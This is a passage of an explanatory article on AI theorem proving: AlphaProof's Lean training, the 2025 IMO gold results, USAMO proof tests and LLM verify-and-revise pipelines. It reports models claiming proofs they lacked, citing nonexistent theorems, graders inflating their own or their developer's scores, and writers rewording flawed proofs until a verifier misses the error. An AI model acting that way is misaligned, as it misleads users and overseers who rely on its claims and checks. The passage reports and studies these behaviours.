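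The hardest subgoal also determines the value of the split. If one subgoal seems to need 3 more steps and the other 12, the position is worth −12 rather than −15. *AlphaProof Paper* (2025), a reader's notes on a blog post by AlphaProof's co-developer Julian Schrittwieser, attributes the same rule to AlphaProof. The rule underestimates the length of the proof, but it keeps the search from working on an easy subgoal when the other may be impossible. *Aristotle* (2025), which describes a later Lean prover, compares this to a two-player game in which the prover chooses the best tactic and an imaginary opponent replies with the hardest subgoal.

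Sometimes the goals can't be proved separately. If a proof needs a number k with k > 3 and k < 5, a prover working on the first goal alone might choose k = 10 and make the second impossible. Wang and colleagues' program splits goals only when they contain no undetermined values like k.

### Eighty million practice problems

AlphaZero could train by playing more games of chess, but AlphaProof needed theorems to prove, and people had written far too few olympiad-style problems in Lean. The team fine-tuned a version of Gemini to translate problems from prose into Lean, using example problems paired with both a Lean version and the reasoning that led to it. The translator produced about 80 million Lean statements from about 1 million problems, or roughly 80 attempts per problem.

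Hubert and colleagues tested the translations internally on 50 past IMO problems and 50 from the Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates. Unfaithful translations could still be useful. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that x + 1/x ≥ 2 for every positive x, and the translator leaves out "positive". The resulting statement is false, and a prover can refute it with x = −1. This doesn't solve the original problem, but it gives the prover practice at finding counterexamples. Hubert says in *DeepMind's latest* that the system was learning "through trial and error", and that working out what was wrong with a bad translation was good exercise.

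Training on mistranslated problems works only because Lean checks each proof against the statement as written. A system that trained on garbled questions in prose would need someone to notice the errors. A faulty translation can still waste computation, because some mistakes make a statement trivial. AlphaProof's developers addressed this in how they selected problems.

### The main training loop

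A scheduler called the matchmaker chooses which statement to attempt and how long to search. Half the time it assigns a disproof, a proof of the statement's negation. The first attempt at a statement gets 250 rounds of search. Each failure raises the budget by 17%, up to a limit of 16,000 rounds, which is reached after 27 failures.

When Lean accepts a proof, the program records each position in it, the tactic that worked there and the number of steps that remained. The network then trains on these records, so it becomes more likely to propose the successful tactics and better at estimating how many steps remain. The program tries the statements again with the updated network and finds proofs that it previously missed. About a tenth of the training examples still come from Mathlib.

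The matchmaker also steers the network away from statements it can already prove reliably. Hubert and colleagues give "interesting" statements a weight of 1, undecided ones 0.1 and fully proved ones 0.001. Disproved statements get a weight of zero, which removes mistranslations once the network has refuted them. The interesting statements are presumably those the network can prove on some attempts but not others, so it has a fair chance of success and can still improve.

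Penalizing steps encourages a prover to fit more work into each tactic, because every tactic incurs the same penalty however much it does. Wang and colleagues measured this effect in their own prover. On problems that it could solve both before and after reinforcement learning, the average proof shrank from 21.7 tactics to 5.2, while the median tactic grew from 19 characters to 66. The network had learned some better approaches, but it had also learned to do more in each tactic. AlphaProof had a similar incentive, which may help explain why its proofs are dense and hard for people to read.

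### Training on a single problem

If the network never proves a statement, this loop gives it no successful tactics to learn from, however long it searches. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof therefore uses test-time reinforcement learning. It generates up to millions of variants of the problem, runs the training loop on them, and keeps retrying the original as the network specialises in that area of mathematics.

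Problem 1 of 2024 shows why a variant might help. It asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to an integer. The answer is the even integers. An easier variant would ask for a proof that no α strictly between 0 and 1 works. Take the smallest n for which nα is at least 1. All the earlier terms are 0 and the last one is 1, so the sum is 1, which isn't a multiple of n. A network that has learned this trick is close to solving the original, because subtracting an even integer from α changes the sum only by a multiple of n. That leaves a short range of values to check, and similar arguments cover the rest of it.

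The variants don't need to be true, since the network can learn from disproofs here too. They don't weaken the guarantee, because Lean still has to accept a proof of the original statement. But this method takes a lot of computation, because the system has to train a large network again for a single exam question.

### What more computation bought

Hubert and colleagues report how AlphaProof's success rate changes with the computation it gets per problem. They measure computation in TPU-days. One TPU-day is a day's use of one TPU, Google's chip for AI, so 500 TPU-days could mean 250 chips running for two days. The IMO columns below come from Google's collection of past problems in Lean, and the Putnam columns come from a similar test set.

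| Computation per problem | IMO algebra | IMO number theory | IMO combinatorics | Putnam algebra | Putnam analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 26.9% | 40.1% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 41.2% | 43.0% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 48.7% | 51.8% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 61.5% | 64.3% |

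The solve rate rises in every column, but only with far more computation. The last row uses 360,000 times as much as the first, and its solve rate is about 28 percentage points higher in IMO algebra. In combinatorics it is 9 points higher, and AlphaProof still failed on four problems out of five.

Moving from search to test-time training also takes a hundred times more computation, so we can't tell from these figures how much the training itself contributed. As a rough comparison, if search had kept improving at the same rate per doubling of computation, the extra computation would have added about 6 or 7 points in IMO algebra and 18 in number theory. The actual gains were 15 and 9. Test-time training looks much better than more search for algebra, but whether it is better for number theory depends on how soon the gains from search would have slowed down.

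Rechecking the published proofs requires the right version of the software. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a thread opened by Wieser (2025), the mathematician Timothy Chow reported that one of the Putnam proofs produced an error when he pasted it into Lean. Another user explained that a tactic it used had changed since AlphaProof wrote the proof. Wieser, who worked on AlphaProof, pointed Chow to the correct version. He added that the team had deliberately published the Putnam proofs only as a PDF because the people behind that test set had worried about solutions leaking.

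### The 2024 exam

People translated all six exam problems by hand because a faulty translation, though harmless in training, could have made a proof worthless. AlphaProof received every problem except Problem 4, which went to AlphaGeometry 2.

Four of AlphaProof's five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For example, Problem 2 asks for all pairs of positive integers (a, b) for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every sufficiently large n. The answer is the single pair (1, 1), which the published Lean theorem already contains. According to the paper, the team asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a publicly available model, for hundreds of candidate answers, giving it some worked examples and letting it run Python code. The candidates included the correct answer for all four problems.

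Filling in a candidate answer turns an open question into an ordinary theorem, which AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. For Problem 1, α = 1 with n = 2 disproves the guess "all integers", since 1 + 2 is not a multiple of 2. Google DeepMind wrote in its announcement that AlphaProof had solved its problems "by determining the answer and proving it was correct". According to the paper, however, a language model working in prose and Python guessed the answers, and AlphaProof found which guess was right and proved it.

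AlphaProof proved Problems 1, 2 and 6, two in algebra and one in number theory, but did not solve Problems 3 and 5, both in combinatorics. It ran test-time training during the contest, and its proofs took up to three days, so even a perfect score would not have met the IMO Grand Challenge's time limit.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and IMO gold medallist, marked the solutions with Joseph Myers. Each of the four solved problems earned 7 points, for a total of 28 out of 42. That was the top of the silver range, one point below the gold cutoff of 29. Gemini had also found the correct answer to Problem 5, but AlphaProof had no proof of it, and the total includes no partial credit for that problem. Without the marking scheme, outsiders can't tell whether the answer alone would have earned the missing point.

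In February 2026 a reader asked in Wieser's thread why a chart in the paper marks Problem 2 of 2024 as unsolved even though the paper prints AlphaProof's proof of it. Nobody had replied by the end of the month. The chart may show a separate run, in which case AlphaProof doesn't solve the same problems every time.

Google DeepMind also tried a Gemini-based system that wrote its proofs in prose on the same exam. The company published no score for it, saying only that the results "showed great promise".

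### Problem 6

Problem 6 attracted the most attention because only five contestants solved it. It concerns functions f from the rational numbers to the rational numbers such that, for every x and y, at least one of these equations is true:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

The task is to find the smallest integer c such that, for every function of this kind, f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values as r varies. The answer is 2.

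A proof has two parts. It must show that no such function produces more than two values, and it must exhibit one that produces exactly two. The first part almost forces a solver to work case by case, because each use of the condition leaves two possibilities. An ordinary proof can begin like this:

1. Put y = x. Both equations then say that f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x).
2. Suppose f(a) = f(b), and apply the condition with x = a and y = b. By step 1, the first equation becomes a + f(a) = f(a) + b and the second becomes b + f(b) = a + f(b). Either way a = b, so f never takes the same value twice.
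3. Step 1 with x = 0 gives f(f(0)) = f(0), so step 2 gives f(0) = 0.
4. Put y = −f(x). The first equation says that f(x + f(−f(x))) = 0, and the second says that x + f(−f(x)) = 0. By steps 2 and 3 these amount to the same thing, so f(−f(x)) = −x.

More substitutions like this lead to the bound of 2. The work suits AlphaProof because each move substitutes something for x and y, Lean tracks the cases, and the search can abandon a substitution that leads nowhere. AlphaProof's own proof of this part is a long series of substitutions and case splits, with no comments explaining why any of them should help.

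The second part requires inventing a function. AlphaProof used f(x) = 2⌈x⌉ − x, where ⌈x⌉ is x rounded up to an integer. Any x and y can be written as x = m − α and y = n − β, where m and n are integers and α and β are at least 0 but less than 1. Then f(x) = m + α and f(y) = n + β. If α ≥ β, the first equation is true because both sides equal m + n + α − β. If α < β, the second is true by the same reasoning. For this function, f(r) + f(−r) is 0 when r is an integer and 2 otherwise, so c can't be 1.

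Gowers said in the announcement that it was "very impressive" for a program to find "a non-obvious construction like this", and that it went well beyond what he had thought possible. The announcement doesn't identify the construction, though the function for Problem 6 fits his description. Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO*, a blog post written before the 2025 exam, judges the system much less favorably, arguing that it still couldn't do anything people would consider creative.

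The case analysis supports the sceptical view, since persistence can replace insight there. The function is harder to attribute to persistence. Substituting values into the condition doesn't produce it, and the network has to write the whole formula in a single tactic, with no reward for getting half of it right. But the formula is short, and a system that runs for days can try many short formulas built from x and rounding. Test-time training might also have taught the network which functions satisfy similar conditions. The finished proof contains only the function that worked. A record of the failed attempts would be better evidence of whether AlphaProof had some reason to try this one, but neither Gowers nor Lemmata had one when judging.

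Lemmata conceded that the formal checker might make AlphaProof easier to scale up, and that AlphaProof might surprise everyone at the 2025 IMO. Google DeepMind entered that exam with a version of Gemini that wrote its proofs in prose. When the AlphaProof paper appeared in November 2025, a reader asked in Wieser's thread whether the team had also tried AlphaProof on the 2025 problems, but got no answer there.

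## The language models that reached gold level in July 2025

In spring 2025 the best public language models still wrote poor olympiad proofs. The main evidence comes from the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a national contest that, like the IMO, sets six proof problems over two days. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) began giving language models that year's USAMO problems within hours of the problems' release, and human experts marked the complete proofs.

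### Proofs on the USA Mathematical Olympiad

Eleven models took the test, and each attempted every problem four times. The prompt stated that human judges would grade the answer and that giving a result without proving it wasn't enough. Each of the four judges had been on a national IMO team or had reached the last stage of selection for one. They practised on three problems from the previous year and wrote their own marking schemes, since the USAMO doesn't publish any. Two judges independently marked each solution out of 7. Five of the models were added late, and their solutions were not fully anonymous.

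The table gives average points for the four best models and for o1-pro, the most expensive. Rounding makes some totals differ slightly from the sums of their rows.

| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 4 | Other four problems | Total out of 42 | Cost of all 24 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 7.0 | 5.3 | 0.4 | 12.6 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 10.3 | $6.23 |
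| o3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 9.1 | $24.17 |
| o4-mini | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 8.0 | $2.21 |
| o1-pro | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | $228.15 |

Nearly all the points came from Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. Only one of the 168 solutions from the seven weakest models earned full marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score among the models available before the problems became public. DeepSeek's May version came out about two months after the problems did, so its training data may include published solutions.

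The models almost always claimed to have a proof, with the notable exception of two attempts by OpenAI's o3 on Problem 2. Students who can't solve an olympiad problem usually know it. The judges recorded the first mistake in each solution, most often a logical one. Claude 3.7, for instance, proved a claim for one case and then used it for every case. OpenAI's o3-mini often called essential steps "trivial". Gemini 2.5 Pro cited works that the judges couldn't find, and did so in all four of its attempts at Problem 6. Most models also repeated the same wrong strategy on every attempt, which limits how much extra attempts can help.

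### Why short answers had not taught proof

Problem 5 shows what was missing. It asks for all positive integers k such that, for every positive integer n, the sum

C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ

is a multiple of n + 1, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 the sum is 1 + 2ᵏ + 1, which is a multiple of 3 only if k is even. With k = 2, the sum for n = 3 is 20, a multiple of 4, and the sum for n = 4 is 70, a multiple of 5. "All even k" is therefore an easy guess, and it is right. Proving that every even k works for every n is nearly the whole problem, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points for it.

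Reinforcement learning on short-answer problems rewards a correct guess from a few small cases as much as a complete argument. Petrov and colleagues found the same kind of guessing in the models' proofs, which extended patterns from small cases to all cases without proof.

A more visible effect of the training was that many models put a final answer in a box even when the problem asked only for a proof. Developers usually instruct models to box their answers so that a program can find them. On Problem 5, a model called QwQ derived that every even k satisfies the condition, but its reasoning about what form the answer could take then became confused, and it boxed the number 2.

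Language models were not yet reliable enough to grade proofs for training. Petrov and colleagues asked three models to grade proofs, giving them the marking scheme, a correct solution and a sample grading. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own proofs an average total of 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 from the human judges. Claude 3.7 inflated scores to a similar degree. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the judges' scores but favoured proofs by OpenAI's models. A model trained against graders like these could raise its score by writing proofs that looked convincing but were wrong.

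People could not grade enough IMO-level proofs either. In June the mathematician and IMO gold medallist Terence Tao said "you can't hire enough humans to grade those", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*.

Even so, proof writing had already improved by then. Google's *Gemini 2.5*, a blog post from May, introduced Deep Think, an experimental mode in which Gemini 2.5 Pro considers several hypotheses before answering. Deep Think scored 49.4% on the USAMO, or about 21 points out of 42, according to Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think* (2025). That was twice what Petrov and colleagues had measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, Google reported this figure itself, and the problems had been public for two months.

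### What the two companies disclosed

On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental, unreleased model had solved five of the six IMO problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) collects the posts in which Wei and his colleagues described it. Two days after the announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported the same result for Google DeepMind.

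Both models earned full marks on Problems 1 to 5 and nothing on Problem 6. That gave each 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold cutoff.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Official problem statements | Official problem statements |
| Output | Proofs in prose | Proofs in prose |
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
| Tools and internet | None | Not stated |
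| Parallel work | Yes, with several agents | Yes, combining several possible solutions |
| New training | Reinforcement learning for hard-to-verify tasks | Reinforcement learning with multi-step reasoning and theorem-proving data |
| Extra help | None disclosed | A curated collection of solutions, and general hints on IMO problems |
| Graders | Three former IMO medallists | IMO coordinators |

OpenAI's core team was Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown. They gave the fullest account of their method in a Sequoia Capital interview, *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The ideas had started to come together about six months earlier, and the final push for the exam took about two months. Wei had been working on a reinforcement learning technique for tasks without an answer key, and some colleagues were sceptical until it showed progress.

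Hsu told Scientific American in another interview (*Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, 2025) that "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers" had contributed a lot to the result. Some grader must therefore have supplied the usable training signal that the spring experiments lacked. The team didn't explain whether people or models did this grading.

They were more open about inference compute. Towards the end of the project they let the model run for hours rather than minutes, and Hsu was surprised by how much the extra time helped. They also ran a lot of computation in parallel, with what Brown called "a multi-agent component". He declined to give details, so outsiders don't know whether the agents wrote separate proofs, divided up the work or criticised each other's drafts.

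Google's term "parallel thinking" is just as vague. Luong and Lockhart explain that the model explores several solutions at once and can combine them before giving a final answer. They also write that they gave Gemini "access to a curated corpus" of good solutions to mathematics problems. This could mean that the solutions were additional training data, or that the model could consult them during the exam, which students are not allowed to do. Brown, by contrast, wrote on X that OpenAI's model had no tools and no retrieval system for looking things up.

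Google's prose model may also have benefited from earlier formal systems. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that a senior figure at Google DeepMind has said AlphaProof generated some of Deep Think's training data. Judging from the proofs, Epoch AI suspects that AlphaGeometry contributed too. On Problem 2, the only geometry problem in 2025, Google's model argued mostly with circles and angles, much as AlphaGeometry does, whereas OpenAI's model converted everything to coordinates.

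Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also compared the proofs in their essay *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025). They describe OpenAI's answer to Problem 2 as more than 300 lines of algebra. They found Google's proofs smooth enough for a textbook, while OpenAI's read like an unpractised speaker muttering reassurances to himself. They took this as a sign that OpenAI's system was "not simply a standard LLM" (large language model).

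Wei called the style "a little atrocious" and told Sequoia Capital that his small team hadn't put much effort into making the output readable. The odd style is therefore poor evidence of an unusual architecture. The team considered having ChatGPT rewrite the proofs but published the originals for transparency.

Neither company's account states the size of its model, the number of parallel attempts, the cost per problem or the full instructions that the model received. The missing instructions matter because even a small hint in them could amount to cheating. The online post *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* gives the example of a prompt for Problem 4 that includes the number 6 anywhere, which its writer would "basically just instantly call" cheating.

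### No answer to Problem 6

OpenAI's model returned "no answer" to Problem 6, although the team had spent a lot of computation on it. Hsu was partly disappointed but glad that the model hadn't made up a proof. The models that Petrov and colleagues tested in spring would almost certainly have claimed to have one.

Brown offered a second example. A mathematics professor at Stanford had sent him the same hard problem after each release of a reasoning model, and each time the answer was wrong. The new model couldn't solve it either, but it responded that it couldn't instead of giving a wrong answer. Two cases are not much evidence, and the team didn't disclose how the system determines when to return no answer. A procedure that compares many parallel attempts might return "no answer" even if each attempt was overconfident. The effect for a user is the same, but the system would then need a lot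 of extra computation to avoid giving a wrong answer.

### Who marked the proofs

In a late June discussion preserved in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Joseph Myers had said that, for fair marking, the coordinators who marked the students' work on a problem should also mark the machine's. He also said that a system that made many attempts would have to select which ones to submit itself, so that people couldn't pick the best.

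Google's grading came closer to this standard. Luong and Lockhart write that IMO coordinators graded the proofs by the same criteria as the students' solutions, and they quote the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the 35 points. OpenAI hired three former medallists, who each marked every proof and had to agree. The medallists did not have the official marking schemes.

This difference hardly matters for a complete and correct proof, which earns 7 points under any scheme. A scheme is needed when a proof has a gap and markers must decide how many points to deduct. Losing a single point would have left OpenAI's model with 34, which earned silver. Markers can also miss mistakes most easily in long, unconventional proofs like its answer to Problem 2. But OpenAI published its proofs, so anyone could check them, and Epoch AI later credited both companies' models with full marks on the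 five problems.

Even the marking of Google's entry covered only the proofs. Dolinar said that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computation they used and whether people had helped, or whether the results could be reproduced (The Sizzle, *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims*, 2025). Luong and Lockhart include a similar caveat at the end of their announcement. Marcus and Davis therefore overstated the IMO's role when they wrote that Google's model had run "under the supervision of the IMO", at least if supervision means that someone independent could vouch for the conditions.

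Some of the graders rejected even the word "official". In *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), who helped to set and mark that year's problems, called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", arguing that asking a few individual coordinators to check some proofs is very different from using a process endorsed by the exam's leadership. Dolinar's public confirmation makes it hard to dismiss Google's grading as a private favour, but neither company had its model examined in a controlled test.

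According to OpenAI, the team entered the first day's problems at around one in the morning, after the students had finished. Hsu kept the systems stable while Wei read the model's partial progress and checked its proofs by hand. Nothing they describe amounts to helping the model, but no outside observer was there to confirm their account.

### Terence Tao's imaginary team leader

Tao explained on the social network Mastodon why such conditions matter. He imagined an IMO team leader who gives the students days instead of hours, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, or lets them use computers and textbooks. The leader might also have all six students work on one problem together, give them hints about promising approaches, and submit only their best solution. If no solution was good enough, the team could withdraw without anyone knowing it had taken part. Students who might miss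 bronze under normal rules could then reliably reach gold.

Some of these changes resemble what the companies did in July. Both systems worked on several lines of thought at once, and Google gave its system general hints. But OpenAI's model had no tools, and both companies kept to the time limit. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl likewise compares a system that generates many solutions and picks the best to several students who work separately and hand in one paper. She expects that human scores would also rise if the rules allowed this.

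Tao's argument is strongest against ranking the machines alongside the students or against each other. It casts less doubt on the progress since spring, because models that almost never solved the harder USAMO problems would have gained little from extra attempts.

Tao added that he wouldn't comment on any self-reported results whose methodology the company hadn't disclosed before the competition. Marcus and Davis read this as a refusal to acknowledge OpenAI's achievement, though he also wrote that his remarks were not about any single result.

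### The dispute over the announcement

OpenAI announced its result within an hour of the students receiving their medals, according to sragavan99, who thought the students deserved the attention for much longer. The news prompted employees of another AI company, which sragavan99 doesn't name, to approach the graders with laptops at the dinner after the closing ceremony and ask them to mark their model's solutions on the spot.

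The companies had received different requests about when to publish. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said his company had waited because the IMO Board wanted independent experts to verify the results and the students to have their acclaim first. People in contact with the organisers reported that the cooperating companies were supposed to wait about a week after the ceremony. Google published after two days, and Hassabis said it had permission. Brown wrote that OpenAI had spoken to one board member, who asked only that it wait until the ceremony was over.

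Both accounts can be true. OpenAI had stayed outside the official process, so it may not have known what the other companies had agreed to. Brown said the IMO had invited OpenAI about two months earlier to take part in a Lean version of the exam. OpenAI declined because it was working on general reasoning in prose, and Brown said nobody offered it a prose option. OpenAI doesn't seem to have broken an agreement, but by staying outside the process it gave up the official confirmation that Google received.

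### Were the models general-purpose?

Brown wrote that OpenAI's system was not "an IMO-specific model" and contrasted it with the programs for poker and the board game Diplomacy that he had spent years on. His claim is mainly about the method rather than the training data. He also wrote on X that the work had involved collecting and curating high-quality mathematical data for training, and Wei belonged to an OpenAI team called MathGen. Google's system was more openly specialised, with theorem-proving data and IMO hints, but it was still a version of a general language model.

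It is unclear whether a method that works for proofs also works for tasks on which experts disagree. Wei told Scientific American that he had chosen mathematics partly because people can agree on whether a proof is correct, which he thought would be harder for poetry. Proofs are difficult to mark automatically but, unlike many real-world tasks, still have a right answer.

The programming contests of 2025 provide some evidence that the method transfers. Jerry Tworek of OpenAI said that the reinforcement learning system behind the IMO model had also helped to train ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and a model that came second in an AtCoder programming final. The Decoder reports that the AtCoder model wrote code for almost ten hours. But using the same training system does not make them the same model, and a computer can score a programming contest without the new techniques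 for judging proofs.

Google's next success has similar limits. Lin and Cheng (2025) reported in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 problems at the September contest. It would have ranked second among the 139 university teams. It also solved a problem that no team solved, which involved finding the fastest way to fill a set of reservoirs through a network of adjustable ducts.

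Lin and Cheng credit some of the same methods as in July, including parallel thinking and new reinforcement learning. But Google had also trained the model on very hard coding problems, and during the contest several agents proposed solutions, ran code and tests, and improved their work based on all the attempts. Adapting a general model to a second contest in about two months is impressive, but the version that competed was different from the one that took the IMO.

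### The version that the public could use

On 1 August Google released a version of Deep Think to subscribers of its Ultra plan, which cost $250 a month (Willison, 2025, *Deep Think in the Gemini app*). This version was a faster variant of the IMO model and reached only bronze level on the 2025 exam in Google's internal evaluation. Google said in *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) that the gold-level model takes hours to work through hard problems, and that it was sharing that model with a small group of mathematicians and academics. Hsu said that OpenAI's advance was "not in GPT‑5", the company's next major release, and that the team hoped to build it into later models.

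The public Deep Think scored 61% on the 2025 exam, or roughly 26 points. Ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 13 points in an outside test that selected its best answers from 32 attempts. The gold-level version scored 9 points more than the public Deep Think, but it was presumably too expensive for Google to offer to customers paying $250 a month. Its cost is unknown. In the USAMO test, an attempt at one problem cost about $1 with o3 and $9.50 with o1-pro, and neither model ran for hours alongside other agents.

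Google commissioned Epoch AI to evaluate the public version of Deep Think but let Epoch keep editorial control. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult problems with short answers, Deep Think set records at the time, scoring 29% on the first three tiers of difficulty and 10% on the fourth. This shows that its strength in mathematics went beyond olympiad problems, though in the app it could also run code and search the web.

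Deep Think did worse on two harder IMO problems from 2024, failing all ten attempts at each. On Problem 5, about the snail and the hidden monsters, it gave the correct answer, 3, four times, but with completely wrong reasoning. On Problem 6, which AlphaProof had solved in 2024, it answered 1 instead of 2 nine times out of ten. It failed even though both problems were public before its training ended, so it could have seen the solutions. Epoch AI could not test the gold-level version, which might have done better. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems solved in July were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve.

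The public model could also still fail at primary-school arithmetic. It was asked how many trucks are needed to carry 80 flagstones of 75 pounds each, with a limit of 2,000 pounds per truck. It divided the total weight by the limit and answered three, but each truck can hold only 26 whole flagstones, so three trucks would leave two behind.

Google's later *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation* claims gold-level performance for a successor model on the three theory problems of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad. Google averaged the results of eight runs. Gemini compared the answers with reference solutions, and independent experts confirmed the level. Physics theory has the same advantage that Wei saw in mathematics, since a marker can compare an answer with an accepted solution. Google's test left out the experimental part of the contest.

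## How a language model checks its own written proofs

A system that writes proofs in prose may produce many drafts, but it can submit only one and has no Lean checker to show which are correct. OpenAI and Google haven't published how their gold-level models chose which draft to submit. Other teams have published their methods, which use a language model to grade the drafts.

A grader can be useful even if it makes mistakes. Suppose that 30 out of 100 drafts are correct, and that a grader accepts 90% of correct drafts and 10% of wrong ones. It accepts 27 correct drafts and 7 wrong ones, so 79% of the accepted drafts are correct. If a second check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, about 24.3 correct drafts and 0.7 wrong ones pass both checks, and 97% of the accepted drafts are correct. However, the two checks together reject almost a fifth of the correct drafts.

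Hard problems need more checks because fewer drafts are correct. If only 1 draft in 100 is correct, a draft that passes one check has an 8% chance of being correct, rising to 45% after passing two checks and 88% after three.

All of this assumes that the checks err independently, which is rare in practice because whether a grader misses a mistake depends largely on the mistake. A false lemma that resembles a well-known theorem can get past the second reading for the same reason it got past the first. If the same model writes and grades, the misconception that caused an error can also keep it from noticing the error. Suppose that half of the 7 wrong drafts above contain a mistake that the grader never notices. Two checks then give 87% instead of 97%, and further checks will not remove those drafts.

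Using different models as graders helps only to a limited extent, because they tend to pass the same flawed proofs. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three models from three developers grade 1,000 olympiad solutions that human experts had already marked. The experts had failed 659 of them, giving each fewer than 6 points out of 7. The published error rates imply that the three models wrongly passed about 63, 120 and 183 of these. All three passed the same failed solution about 45 times, compared with about 3 times if their mistakes had been independent. Some of those 45 were probably near misses, since a solution worth 5 points counted as failing, but a grader has to catch near misses too.

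### Picking one draft out of 32

The group behind the spring USAMO test also tested public models on the 2025 IMO, this time letting each model choose among its own drafts (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025, *MathArena*). For each answer, the model wrote 32 drafts and ran a knockout tournament, comparing two at a time and keeping the one it judged better until one was left. Each model produced four answers per problem this way, and two human judges marked every answer.

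| Model | Total out of 42 | P1 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P2 and P6 together | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | $54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 | $108 |
| o3 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | $56 |
| o4-mini | 6.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | $26 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.3 | $132 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | $15 |

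No model reached 40%, and GPT-5, which came out after the exam, also fell short of the 19 points needed for bronze. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score before GPT-5's release. Epoch AI thought the results "weren't half bad".

One of the judges looked through some of the unselected drafts and guessed that without the tournament, the scores would have dropped below 10%. According to the judge, some of the rejected drafts read more coherently than the winners but had more factual errors, so the models weren't simply choosing the best-written proof.

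A knockout tournament always produces a winner, even when all 32 drafts are wrong. It can also eliminate the only correct draft, which has to win five rounds in a row. If the model recognizes that draft 90% of the time in each round, the draft wins the tournament only 59% of the time. The scores don't measure how often a model discarded a correct draft.

The winning proofs also contained faults that the models should have caught when judging them. In the proofs it picked over the alternatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro still cited theorems that don't exist, though less often than on the USAMO.

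### Criticizing and revising a draft

Choosing among drafts can't repair one that is nearly right. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, therefore put public models into a scaffold that revises each draft. Their first version used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, code and all other tools switched off. One run goes like this:

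1. The model drafts a solution. The prompt puts rigour ahead of the final answer and tells the model to present proven partial results if it can't finish.
2. The model reviews and improves its draft.
3. The same model, under a new prompt, acts as a verifier. It goes through the solution step by step and lists the problems without trying to fix them. A false statement or a logical fallacy is a "critical error". A claim that may be true but lacks a proper argument is a "justification gap", and the verifier assumes the claim and reads on.
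4. In an optional step, the model reviews this list and deletes complaints that are mistaken.
5. The model revises the solution and sends it back to step 3.
6. The program accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times, and rejects one that keeps producing critical errors or major gaps.

The second step exists because Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per request. It almost always used them all on the first draft, which was usually poor. Asking it to continue gave it up to 32,768 more.

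If the verifier had the same error rates as the grader in the example and its mistakes were independent, five checks would accept one in 100,000 wrong drafts and 59% of correct ones. But its mistakes may not be independent, because all five checks use the same model and prompt, and Huang and Yang ran Gemini at a low temperature, which makes repeated outputs more alike. They didn't measure the verifier's accuracy, but they report from experience that it seldom misses a critical error, that another run usually catches one it has missed, and that it more often flags gaps no mathematician would mind.

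Revision creates a further risk because the writer sees the verifier's objections and keeps changing the proof until none remain. It can remove an objection by fixing the mistake or by rewording it so that the verifier misses it. Huang and Yang even encourage rewording when the writer rejects an objection. This is sensible if the writer is right, just as an author would rephrase a passage that a referee had misunderstood.

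### How solid the five solutions are

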